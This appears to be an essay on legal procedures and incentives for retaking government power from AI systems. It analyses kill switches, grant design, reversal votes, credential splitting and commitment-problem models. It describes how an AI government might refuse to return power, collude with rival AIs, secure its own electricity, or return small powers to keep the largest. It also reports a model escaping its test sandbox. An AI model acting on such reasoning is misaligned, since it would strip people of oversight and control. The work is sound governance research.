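Human rulers who refuse to leave need help from many other people, any of whom may decline. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the streets and detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Such refusals are never certain; in 2017, for example, most of Venezuela's army stayed loyal to Maduro. But a ruler can't know in advance how many soldiers will obey, and each refusal makes the next one easier.

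An AI government might not need anyone's help. The same systems could direct the drones, pay the remaining staff, keep the records and decide which orders were genuine. Many of them might be copies of one model and tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they would be more likely than soldiers in a human army to all comply or all refuse.

If the systems were disposed to comply, this uniformity would help, and a reversal might go more smoothly than any human transfer of power. The outcome would then depend on the systems' dispositions and their incentives to give power back. But people would most want a convention when they had come to doubt those dispositions. An ordinary convention can succeed against rulers who are determined to stay because other people can desert them, but equally determined AI systems with full control of the state might not rely on anyone who could desert.

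Keeping more than one independent actor in the state would restore part of the protection. To prevent power grabs, Adelstein suggests handing decisions to a collection of AI systems from different developers, on condition that they agree, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. If one system tried to ignore a convention, the others might refuse to go along. The systems could still share a flaw, since developers learn from one another and use similar training data. Governments could also keep people in some of the posts that a reversal depends on, such as those that control weapons, so that someone could still refuse an order.

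### Redesigning a government or taking back a power

Even a convention that everyone obeyed might be too slow. If Michigan had voted yes in November 2026, parties would probably have held primaries for the 148 delegates in May 2027 and voters would have elected them in August, according to CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026). The convention would have first met in October, eleven months after the vote, and voters would still have had to approve its draft. Chile spent more than three years on two attempts to replace its constitution but kept the old one.

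Such delays are reasonable when people are redesigning a whole government, because they need time to argue about courts, taxes and rights. But people who want to retake control from an AI system may only need to decide whether to return decisions in a certain field to human officeholders, and they shouldn't have to reopen the rest of the constitution to do that.

A convention can be limited to a single subject. Dinan notes that Tennessee held one in 1971 that was limited to how the state classified property for taxation. Tennessee had a working government, independent of the convention, that could hold the delegates to that subject, while the delegates in Philadelphia had only a weak Congress above them.

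Locke wrote that when power returns to the people, they may set up a new form of government or keep the old form and put it "in new hands". Keeping the old form is simpler because only a new form calls for a convention. People would need an existing set of human offices, rules for filling them, and a quick decision that the AI systems' authority over those offices has ended. They could hold a convention later, once humans were back in office, if they wanted a different constitution.

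## A legal procedure for taking back control from AI

Returning power to existing human offices may be simpler than writing a new constitution, but someone still has to start the process, count the votes and take over the passwords. People could settle these matters much more easily before a handoff than after it. The philosopher William MacAskill has outlined a meeting where they might do this, though he designed it for a wider purpose.

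### A convention before the handoff

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, proposes a one-month convention at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He presents the idea as work in progress. A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month from that point and to host the convention.

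MacAskill wants the delegates to meet before AI takeover is a serious risk, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country by stealing its models, withholding essential equipment or even threatening nuclear retaliation. But he thinks they should meet late enough that politicians can see the intelligence explosion coming and AI can give good advice.

Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and didn't try to steal models. The United States would probably still have the final say, much as it wrote almost all of the United Nations Charter. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects with little or no law, such as limits on further AI development, new weapons, the resources of space and the rights of digital beings. They would also consider how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police officers.

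One objection is that the leading country would refuse to pause, because it could gain all the power by continuing. MacAskill replies that the promise would make theft and pre-emptive attack less likely, and that political leaders may be uneasy about an upheaval that could unseat them. Another objection is that the treaties might become worthless once one country was far stronger than the rest. He answers that this country might honour them anyway, or that the treaties could make further AI development an international project. This answer is less convincing, because a joint project protects the weaker members only if the strongest can't leave and take the technology with it.

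The plan also depends on how fast the intelligence explosion happens. If it took days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it were very slow, ordinary politics could cope. A leader less than a month ahead would lose its advantage during the pause. MacAskill accepts these limits, but expects the explosion to take months or a few years and the leader to be more than a month ahead. He thinks the most compelling alternative is to write the rules now. He prefers to wait because delegates would know more by then, and he expects that planning a convention would prompt people to start drafting early, as constitutional conventions often do.

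All of this would happen before a handoff. A convention held afterwards would lose most of its advantages. Pausing frontier research does not interrupt pension payments, but pausing an AI government might. The AI systems would be both the delegates' best advisers and a party to the dispute, and the expert panel might depend on statistics those systems had compiled. People could put pressure on the AI systems only through what they still controlled, such as the electricity supply to data centres.

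MacAskill's convention would therefore be more useful for writing the terms of a later reversal. One of his readers pointed out that countries might make larger concessions if they thought they would never have to honor them. Governments that doubt AI will ever run anything important might similarly sign a strong reversal clause, though they would have little reason to spend money preparing to use it.

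### A bargain with a renegotiation date

Governments have accepted an unequal arrangement before, on condition that they would renegotiate it. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded INTELSAT to own and run a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the technology and wanted a quick victory in the space race. The interim agreements gave it 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5 percent, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return, the United States promised to negotiate definitive agreements later, when it expected its lead to have shrunk.

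The treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), required INTELSAT's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, in a report that represented "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The governments hoped to have the new agreements in force by January 1, 1970.

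The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, both on time. But the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to INTELSAT in a transition that lasted until 1979.

INTELSAT's deadlines worked for steps that one body could take alone, but not for the step that needed everyone to agree. The delay favoured the side that already had power, because Article XV kept the interim terms in force until new ones replaced them. The same clause in a grant of authority to an AI system would let the system keep that authority until the talks ended. Drafters could copy INTELSAT's timetable but end the interim terms on a fixed date.

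In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill also borrows heavily from INTELSAT for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. He tries to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. The American lead in satellites was shrinking, so it made sense to trade later influence for a quick start. In both uses of the model, however, the lead that AI systems have over people would probably grow. People would be in their strongest position at the beginning, so they should settle the terms of reversal then rather than at a later conference.

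### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

COMSAT took years to hand over a satellite network, whereas OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on November 9, 2026, describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job has an identification number, and each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still valid. Once someone cancels the number, the software rejects all further requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that helps the system handle a huge volume of checks. If Control Room fails, the software rejects every request.

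This design doesn't rely on the job's own code to obey an order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying program may keep running but can't get anything more from the model. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and people may take much longer to decide to give it.

In September, a model in training used a gap in its isolated test environment to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor issued an alert within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after that. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it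 should have stopped. OpenAI already had a default for doubtful cases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the process is supposed to halt. Such a default still needs a working mechanism to carry it out.

Control Room covers research jobs, which can be stopped without interrupting pension payments. If a government halted its AI budget system in 35 seconds, by the next payday it would need officials who knew whom to pay, had the authority to pay them and could get into the accounts. Without them, the government could cease to function by the end of the month.

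### Writing the grant

The procedure below combines ideas from MacAskill and INTELSAT with Control Room's design and existing law on delegated power. No country has adopted it. Suppose a country is about to give an AI system control of its budget, power grid and government purchasing.

The written grant could list each power the system receives, or hand over whole departments with a few exceptions. A list shows exactly what people would have to take back, but legislators must keep amending it, and busy officials may let the system act outside it. A general grant needs fewer amendments, but there is a risk that nobody will know how much the system controls when people want to take control back.

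Neither form covers handoff by drift. To cover it, the law could require an office to register any type of decision in which it accepted the AI system's recommendation at least 95 percent of the time for a year. Registered decisions would fall under the same terms as the written grant. Officials could avoid the rule by rejecting a few trivial recommendations, and honest offices would have more paperwork. But without a register, there may be no formal grant to revoke.

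The grant should also stop the system from changing the grant's terms, training a successor without consent, or signing contracts that outlast its authority. Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, would go further and block any government act unless the system had first worked out how to undo it. Taken literally, this would stop a government from demolishing a building. A milder rule would require a human signature for anything irreversible, though officials with many such decisions to review might sign without reading them.

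The default matters more than any of these limits. Under active revocation, the AI's authority continues until people vote to end it. Under default lapse, it ends on a set date unless people vote to renew it. The two differ most when people reach no decision, for instance because someone blocks the vote.

In the earlier worked example, a handoff has a 0.9 chance of being good, and a good handoff is worth 100, a bad one −500 and human control 0. If politics deadlocks, active revocation leaves every bad handoff in place, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 500, or 50. Default lapse ends every good one, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 100, or 90, if people can't soon renew the grant. If they can soon renew a grant that lapsed by accident, and end up with 80 instead of 100, the expected loss from lapse is only 0.9 × 20, or 18. Lapse is then the better default unless the chance of a good handoff is above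 about 96 percent.

A grant that lapses by default should therefore be easy to renew. For example, voters could have a year to restore it on the same terms. A one-year grant lets people catch mistakes early, but renewal may become a formality, as it did with national emergencies in the United States. A five-year grant allows a proper assessment but leaves a bad system in place for longer, so the country also needs a way to end the grant early.

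### Starting a reversal and voting on it

If only the legislature can start an early reversal, elected officials are responsible for it, but members who rely on the AI system to write their budgets may never act. A petition signed by 5 percent of voters could start a reversal without them, but rich campaigners can pay people to collect signatures, and repeated petitions would keep the country in constant uncertainty. An expert panel like MacAskill's could respond to technical evidence that voters never see, but the few people who understand the system may have worked for its developer.

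People inside the administration may notice trouble first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) would let both the technical staff and the leaders of an American government AGI project trigger an emergency pause. Staff could also raise concerns through a representative who kept them anonymous. The country could let all of these people start a reversal, as long as none could complete it. Starting one would lead only to an investigation, a temporary restriction on the AI system and a vote, so a false alarm would do limited harm.

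The effect of a voting threshold depends on what happens if the vote fails. A two-thirds requirement makes it harder for people to take back control from an AI system if they must vote to revoke its authority, but easier if its authority expires unless they vote to renew it.

| Rule | Votes that end the AI system's authority | If no valid vote takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation by simple majority | More than half | Authority continues |
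| Revocation by two thirds | At least two thirds | Authority continues |
| Renewal by simple majority | Half | Authority ends |
| Renewal by two thirds | Just over a third | Authority ends |

With a low threshold for ending the grant, a narrow majority could remove a good system during a bad month and the next majority could restore it, so control of the power grid would change with every swing in opinion. A high threshold would let a minority keep a bad system in place.

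INTELSAT used a voting threshold that fell over time. Major decisions normally needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of them, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, which Forethought notes was exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The European members could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. A reversal could work similarly. Three fifths of voters could end the grant at once, while a smaller majority would have to campaign again and confirm its decision in a second vote 60 days later.

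Voters also need information that doesn't come from the system they are judging. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) proposes an independent inspector general for government AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems, but warns that the agencies under inspection may capture the office. A rival AI system could check the accounts faster than human inspectors, but it might share the first system's flaws or belong to a company that wants the contract. Human auditors could reduce both problems by getting payment records directly from banks, meter readings from substations and prices from suppliers. The country would have to pay them every year, even when nobody wanted a reversal, because auditors who started work after a petition would have no earlier data to compare their findings with.

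### The transfer

Until the transfer is complete, the AI system could keep its full powers, stop work or act as a caretaker. With full powers, it could make commitments that limit what the next government can do. If it stopped work, the power might fail. A caretaker would pay wages and pensions under the last approved budget, keep the grid stable and extend expiring contracts for 90 days at a time. It would start nothing new, delete no records and make no changes to itself. Someone would still have to decide whether, say, an urgent order for electrical transformers counted as new business, and a slow decision could cause a blackout.

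Officials could take back every power on one day. This avoids divided control, but a mistake would affect all services at once. They could instead begin with the easiest tasks and learn as they go, but the AI system would meanwhile keep the powers it would need to obstruct them. It seems better to begin with the credentials and the records, then take back procurement, the budget and finally the grid. Procurement comes early because new contracts can bind a government for years. The grid comes last because an operator's mistake can kill people within hours. Since the AI system would control the electricity supply for longest, people should have a separate, manual way to cut the power to its data centres.

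Someone has to hold the credentials in the meantime. If one office holds them, whoever controls that office controls the state. Cryptographers can instead split a key among five people so that it works only when enough of them cooperate. If each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when people need the key, a key that requires all five works only 59 percent of the time, while one that requires any three works 99 percent of the time. If each keyholder also has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt, enough to misuse the three-person key, is less than 1 percent.

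These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently, which they won't if one president appointed them all or the army can arrest three of them in a night. Different institutions should therefore choose them. A developer that owns the data centres can also obstruct a change of government. The state could own them instead, but it would have to pay for them and employ people who can run them.

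The AI system shouldn't certify its own removal. The new officeholders are not much better suited to do it, because they might announce success early to take the credit, or late to keep temporary powers. A court could decide whether the removal is complete, with help from the auditors, who would check whether the officials' own aims and judgments explain a sample of their decisions. This would take months, and some officials might reject the AI system's advice just to look independent.

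Rehearsals would make every step more likely to work. Exercises on paper are cheap, but a comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that reviewing someone else's options doesn't exercise the ability to come up with them, decide under pressure and carry out the decision. Officials would learn more by running one region themselves for a week each year, though residents would have to put up with some late payments and power cuts. The government could also test its technical controls by having rival AI systems look for ways the incumbent might keep control after losing its credentials. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test, in which teams of the company's strongest models constantly try to break out of its research systems.

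### A worked case

Suppose the country adopts these rules, with a five-year grant and only human voters. In the third year, auditors compare suppliers' invoices with the AI system's accounts and find that three firms now get 55 percent of public contracts, up from 20 percent. One of them maintains the AI system's data centres. The system reports that these firms are the cheapest, and the auditors can't rule out that this is true. Six percent of voters sign a petition for reversal. The AI system becomes a caretaker, and officials schedule a vote for 90 days later.

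Five million people vote on paper. Of these, 2.48 million vote to end the grant, 2.44 million vote to keep it and 80,000 leave the question blank. The votes to end it are 50.4 percent of the answers but only 49.6 percent of all ballots. A difference of this kind kept Hawaii and Maryland from holding conventions. The grant's terms, set in advance, exclude blank ballots from the count, but supporters of the AI system allege miscounts in two cities.

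A court has 21 days to decide and orders a hand recount. The AI system keeps only caretaker powers throughout, so its supporters can't restore its full powers by dragging out the case. If the court annulled the vote, officials would have to hold another within 60 days, and the grant would still lapse on its original date. But the court upholds the result on day 111. Because the first majority was below three fifths, people vote again on day 150, and 53 percent choose to end the grant.

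The next day, three of the five keyholders replace the credentials for the government's bank accounts, archives and data centres. Procurement officers start signing contracts two weeks later. They can't review 40,000 purchases a month, so they decide on the large ones themselves and write the rules for the rest. The legislature passes a temporary budget that repeats last year's figures, which gives the treasury six months to learn how to write a new one.

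On day 230, while human operators are still learning to run the grid, an ice storm brings down two major power lines. The operators can't rebalance the network fast enough. Half the country may lose power if the government refuses the AI system's help, but if the government restores the system's full authority over the grid, it may struggle to end that authority a second time.

Assis proposes a crisis authority that would suit this situation. It would expire automatically after 72 hours, and its holder couldn't extend it or issue orders that outlasted it. He hasn't settled what should trigger it, so in this country the grid regulator declares the emergency. The keyholders then issue a credential that works only on the grid and only for 72 hours, and the legislature may renew it once. Even if renewed, the credential would expire before a two-week storm ended. The government would then have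 to break its own rule or manage without the AI system, so it should consider such storms when deciding how long the credential lasts.

The storm passes and the credential expires. On day 330, the auditors report that procurement officers reject about a fifth of the AI system's advice, while the grid operators accept nearly all of its second-by-second instructions for balancing supply. The operators' high acceptance rate doesn't prevent certification, because technical decisions such as setting the voltage don't require an elected government. The political decisions about a grid are who loses power first in a shortage and where to build new lines, and the auditors find that people are making those. The court certifies the reversal nearly eleven months after the petition.

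### When a faction wants the reversal

The people behind that petition might have wanted the AI system for themselves. In an essay for Forethought, Adelstein warns that companies and governments may try to control whichever AI systems receive power in a handoff, and he would stop any system that narrowly serves one entity from gaining too much power. The same danger arises when people take power back. A faction could take an AI government's credentials, give the system new instructions and call the result human control, all without dismantling it.

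Rozenshtein's work on the American presidency suggests how much a faction could gain by taking over the AI system. He argues that the real limits on presidents have always been practical. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, some of whom will delay, misread or quietly resist their orders. But an AI system trained on a president's speeches and decisions could check every memo against the president's wishes, and supply opinions on matters the president had never considered. After a handoff, there might be few officials left to resist, so anyone who took over the AI system would control the bureaucracy more fully than any president has.

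A faction would probably start by claiming an emergency. Rozenshtein expects AI-enabled attacks to justify near-permanent emergency powers, with the president's own AI systems perhaps judging what counts as a threat. A faction could similarly announce that the AI government was malfunctioning, cite an analysis by its own AI system and demand an immediate transfer of control.

Splitting the returned powers would reduce the reward for starting a reversal. The budget could return to the legislature, procurement to an independent agency and the grid to its regulator, so that no one office received everything. The rules could also bar officials who start a reversal from receiving any of these powers. Assis describes a harsher version, in which officials who vote to activate crisis authority immediately give up their posts until the outcome is clear. This would discourage plotters, but also honest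 officials, and it would remove experienced officials in the middle of a crisis. Splitting authority also creates continuing problems, because offices that must cooperate can block or blame one another.

A delay would give people time to check a faction's claims. A forged scandal may not survive 90 days of scrutiny and a second vote. But if the AI system really is scheming, the delay would also give it time to prepare.

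The country could reduce this conflict by making it quick to restrict the AI system and slow to take over its powers. Any three keyholders could confine it to caretaker work within minutes, using controls like OpenAI's, but nobody would receive its powers until the votes and the court case were over. A faction might still abuse the quick step by repeatedly restricting the system, then presenting itself as the solution to the resulting paralysis. Each restriction should therefore expire after a month unless the legislature extends it or a reversal is under way. Rozenshtein suggests a similar limit of 30 or 60 days for emergency declarations.

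Courts could check that the people behind a reversal followed the rules and that each power went to the right office. Rozenshtein notes that American courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, though in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. He recommends technical training for judges and court-appointed AI experts, but concedes that judges who understand a system may still defer, and that secrecy rules could hide the evidence. If judges missed their deadline, the safer default would be to keep the AI system restricted and halt the transfer, which would leave a caretaker running the country until the court ruled.

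These protections would be hard to add later, since presidents can veto limits on their own power. Before a handoff, no party can be sure whether it will be the one able to exploit a reversal, so all have some reason to accept limits. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise wants an AGI project to write down in advance how it would respond to an internal power grab.

People might also want the AI system to refuse to transfer power to an obvious usurper, as the missile system in Plan A would refuse to take part in a coup. But a system that can refuse an unlawful reversal can also refuse a lawful one, so it would have to accept a human court's ruling on whether a reversal was lawful, even when it was confident that the court was wrong.

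## Why a holder of power would give it back

A court can rule that an AI system must hand over its powers, but the ruling takes effect only if the system complies or somebody can make it comply. People can easily get the system to promise compliance before they grant it those powers. At that point it controls very little and they can still decline to deploy it, so any system that wanted power would agree to return it. But the system would have to keep the promise years later, when it runs the budget, the power grid and perhaps the police. Economists call this a commitment problem. One side makes a promise while it is weak, and the other side can foresee that the promiser may have no reason to keep it after becoming strong.

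### Kings who borrowed money

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use loans to English kings to illustrate the problem. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. More renewals followed, and the Crown stopped paying interest, cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority, and didn't repay the principal until 1628.

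A king who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay, because lenders remember defaults. North and Weingast think this reason is often too weak. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about the terms of his next loan, and one who finds a richer source of money can do without his old lenders. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

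Private borrowers are also tempted to default, but a court can take their property if they do. The economist Acemoglu points out that people who hold political power can't make their promises binding in this way, because no outside body has the force to hold them to their commitments. A human government could enforce the commitments of an AI system working under it, but an AI government, like the king, would have no outside body above it to enforce its commitments.

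Parliament reduced the problem by limiting what a king could get away with. After William and Mary replaced James II in the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it, so lenders didn't have to rely on the king's honesty. Parliament's side had dethroned two kings by then, and the Declaration of Rights set out what might justify removing another. William gained as well, because Parliament voted him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders now expected repayment. Historians still argue about how much the settlement explains, partly because interest rates didn't fall straight away.

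The Crown's opponents had also been lucky earlier in the century. North and Weingast doubt that they would have beaten Charles I if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did.

### Legal power and actual power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, distinguish de jure power, which the political system allocates, for example to the party that wins an election, from de facto power, which a group has because of what it can do to others by force. A crowd that could storm the palace has de facto power, but usually not for long.

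In their theory of how countries become democratic, an elite holds all the offices, but citizens in such a crowd are occasionally organised well enough to threaten a revolution. The elite can promise to share its wealth for years, but the citizens know it will have no reason to keep paying once they go home. They therefore demand the vote, which will give them a say in later decisions when they can no longer threaten a revolution.

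People about to hand off decisions to AI are in a similar position to the crowd. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, those people should use their early advantage to settle who will hold power later, and rely less on assurances about how the AI systems will use it.

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, finds a gap in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. If citizens will be too weak next year to insist on the money, the theory has to explain why they won't also be too weak to defend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that people form parties and unions around the vote and will fight to keep them, and that citizens may also gain more control over the army. Levinson agrees that this sort of investment makes institutions last. American homeowners, for example, defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest.

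People would also come to rely on an AI government. Companies would design products around its purchasing rules, and families would plan around its pensions. After 20 years, many voters might have more to lose from a reversal than from another renewal.

### A condition for returning power

Someone who cares only about the consequences will return power if

value of returning power ≥ value of keeping power − (probability of the penalty × size of the penalty).

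The value of returning power covers everything the holder expects to have afterwards, judged by its own aims. The value of keeping power is what it expects to have if it refuses and nobody punishes it. The size of the penalty is how much worse off punishment would leave it. A king might be executed, and an AI system might lose its computing power and with it any chance to pursue its aims. The probability is the holder's own estimate of how likely people are to impose the penalty, which depends on whether they are able and willing to do so.

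Suppose keeping power is worth 100 to its holder, returning it is worth 60, and the penalty for refusing is 200. Refusing is then worth 100 minus 200 times the probability of the penalty. This equals 60 when the probability is 0.2, so people must be able to impose the penalty with a probability of at least 0.2 for returning power to be worth at least as much as refusing.

| Probability of the penalty | Value of refusing | Size of penalty needed |
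|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 4,000 |
| 0 | 100 | No penalty is enough |

Harsher threats stop helping as the probability that they will be carried out falls towards zero. A constitution could order the deletion of any AI system that ignored a vote, but this wouldn't deter a system that knew nobody could carry out the order. Such a system would return power only if it valued doing so at least as much as keeping it, which it might if it wanted people to decide.

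The commitment problem arises because the probability changes after the handoff. Suppose it starts at 0.6 and halves every year as the AI system takes over more work. After one year the probability is 0.3, and the system would still comply. After about 19 months the probability drops below 0.2. By the end of a five-year grant it is less than 0.02, so the promise is no longer credible, even though it was when people accepted it.

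### How constitutions enforce themselves

Many presidents who would like to stay in office leave on time, even though a written constitution can't punish them for staying. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a problem of coordination among citizens. A ruler who abuses everyone will probably fall, but one who abuses only one group can survive because the other groups have little reason to take risks for the victims. Citizens can protect themselves by treating an abuse of any group as an abuse of all, but they first have to agree on what counts as an abuse, and a constitution can record that agreement.

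Weingast applies his argument to the revolution of 1688. North and Weingast describe how the Crown had rewritten the charters of many towns in the 1680s to shut out its opponents, the Whigs. Those towns sent 104 members to Parliament, only one of them a Whig. James II might have kept his throne if he had stopped there. But he turned on his own supporters, and they joined the Whigs to remove him.

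Citizens also need to know when to act. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) argues that a calendar of elections can provide the signal. An earlier draft (Fearon 2006) models a ruler who divides money each year between herself and the citizens. Protesting harms the citizen who does it, but the ruler falls if enough citizens protest. If each citizen sees only his own share, someone who gets nothing can't tell whether the ruler has robbed everyone or only him. Protesting alone would hurt him and achieve nothing, so nobody protests and the ruler takes everything.

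A fixed election date changes this because if the ruler cancels or blatantly rigs the election, everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too. The result also combines millions of people's separate observations of the ruler's performance. If she loses but stays in office, each citizen knows that many others are dissatisfied and that this is the moment to protest. When the threat of protest is credible, she leaves without anyone having to protest.

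*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) makes a similar argument about law in general. People can enforce a rule without a central authority by refusing to cooperate with anyone who breaks it. But they need a shared standard for what counts as breaking it that is public, clear and stable, or they will punish different things at different times.

A procedure for reversing a handoff could therefore help even without a police force to enforce it. If the law sets the date of the vote, specifies how to count blank ballots and names a court to announce the result, every engineer, banker and police officer learns on the same day that the AI system's authority has ended. Without such rules, each of them might think the system had held power too long but wait for someone else to act first.

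In the numerical example, a good procedure might raise the probability of the penalty from 0.05 to 0.4 without adding any soldiers, but only by coordinating people who can each withhold something. If nobody can refuse, the AI system will face no penalty even though everyone knows it has broken the rules.

### What automation removes

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) lists many ways in which leaders depend on people who may not cooperate. Employees can quit or talk to a reporter. Most soldiers won't fire on their own country's civilians. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, declined to treat a warning of American missiles as an attack because he judged it to be false. A dictator needs loyal henchmen, and the most capable people often refuse the job. Even a cruel ruler has to keep the population productive enough to supply an army.

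Fisher worries mainly about human leaders with obedient machines, but an AI system that held power itself would benefit just as much if these people were absent.

Protest would also lose much of its effect. In *The political power of civil society*, Desierto and Koyama model political insiders who can weaken a ruler directly by joining the opposition. Ordinary citizens can only make the country harder to govern and hope that insiders then defect. A fully automated government would have no human insiders to defect, and work such as tax collection could continue through a month of mass protest.

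This protection could disappear suddenly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a government needs the help of 20 officials to ignore a vote, each official has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal brings on the penalty. The chance that at least one refuses is 64 percent. If the government replaces 15 of them with AI systems that never refuse, the chance falls to 23 percent, still above the 20 percent needed in the example. After one more replacement it is 19 percent, and the holder keeps power. The sixteenth replacement would look much like the fifteenth to everyone involved. Real officials influence one another, and a ruler can pick the most compliant ones, so a real government would need a wide safety margin.

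Fearon also sets out a model, based on the work of political scientist Adam Przeworski, which suggests that a side without force can bargain for little. In the model, two parties can either hold regular elections or fight once for permanent control, and fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Each party accepts elections if its chance of winning them is at least its chance of winning the fight multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive.

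Suppose a fight would destroy 30 percent of what two parties are fighting over. If they are equally strong, both will accept elections as long as each has between a 35 and a 65 percent chance of winning. A party that is certain to win the fight will accept elections only if it has at least a 70 percent chance of winning them, so the weaker party can expect to govern at most 30 percent of the time. If an AI system could seize control without destroying anything, people would have nothing to bargain with. This point about bargaining power holds despite Fearon's objection that a coin toss would do as well as an election in this model.

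### Rival AI systems

If people can no longer impose the penalty, other AI systems might, provided they monitor one another as described in *Types of Handoff to AIs*.

An ambitious AI system might have its own reasons to accept such a check. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) argues that a leader who can cheat supporters one at a time will struggle to recruit any, so it is in his interest to let them meet in a council where they can judge him together and remove him. Similarly, an AI system that needed help from other systems might agree to let them judge it. But Myerson's council protects the leader's supporters, who have no particular reason to punish him for cheating everyone else. A council of AI systems might defend its members' share of computing power and ignore a human vote.

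Stasavage (2002) raises a related doubt about North and Weingast's account in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*. He argues that giving more actors a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on how partisan interests are structured. Three AI systems with vetoes would protect a reversal only if at least one of them would use its veto for that purpose.

The main danger is collusion. Suppose an incumbent AI system ignores a vote, and each of three rival systems has a 30 percent chance of siding with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three side with it is less than 3 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that they share a flaw that makes them all side with it, the total rises to about 22 percent. Adding a hundred more systems that could share the flaw would not bring it below 20 percent.

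AI systems might also collude deliberately. Human conspirators face a commitment problem, because each has reason to doubt that the others will share the spoils. AI systems may be better at solving it, since *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that they could be more trustworthy partners in a deal if others can inspect their code. That would be useful when they negotiate treaties for people, but dangerous if people rely on AI systems' distrust of one another to prevent collusion.

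Even an honest contest between AI systems might leave people no better off. A system strong enough to remove the incumbent could take its place, and people would then need a way to make it return power.

### Control of electricity and chips

People could keep physical control of something the AI systems need, such as power stations, data centres or chip factories. Parliament had a similar hold over the Stuart kings, who needed it to vote them taxes for their wars. But this hold lasts only until the ruler finds another supply. In the 1630s, new customs duties brought Charles I close to managing without Parliament. An AI government that controlled the budget could build its own power stations, and it could give good reasons for doing so if the country was short of electricity.

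People must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose an AI system that has kept control too long does them 30 units of harm, while cutting the power to its data centres would do 50, because the same machines run hospitals and food deliveries. They won't cut the power, and a system that can predict this will estimate the probability of the penalty as near zero, even if the switch works perfectly. Separate backup systems for hospitals and food would make the threat more believable, because cutting the power would then do less harm.

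### Granting power in stages

People could also hand over powers one at a time and ask for each one back before granting the next. This would build on the task-by-task deference that Redwood Research describes.

Small grants are easier to enforce. If keeping a power is worth 10, returning it is worth 6 and the penalty is still 200, people need only a 0.02 chance of being able to impose the penalty. For the same reason, a system that returns a small power hasn't shown that it would return a large one. A system that planned to keep the last and largest power would return all the earlier ones, because people would never grant it the last if it didn't.

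Handing over power in stages helps more if people are prepared to stop partway. They could grant further powers only while their chance of being able to impose the penalty remained well above 0.2. Some decisions would then stay with people permanently, and a country that accepted this limit might fall behind rivals that didn't.

### Benefits that continue afterwards

People could also make returning power more attractive. If an AI system expected to keep its computing power and some interesting work, returning power might be worth 95 to it instead of 60. People would then need to impose the penalty with a probability of only 0.025.

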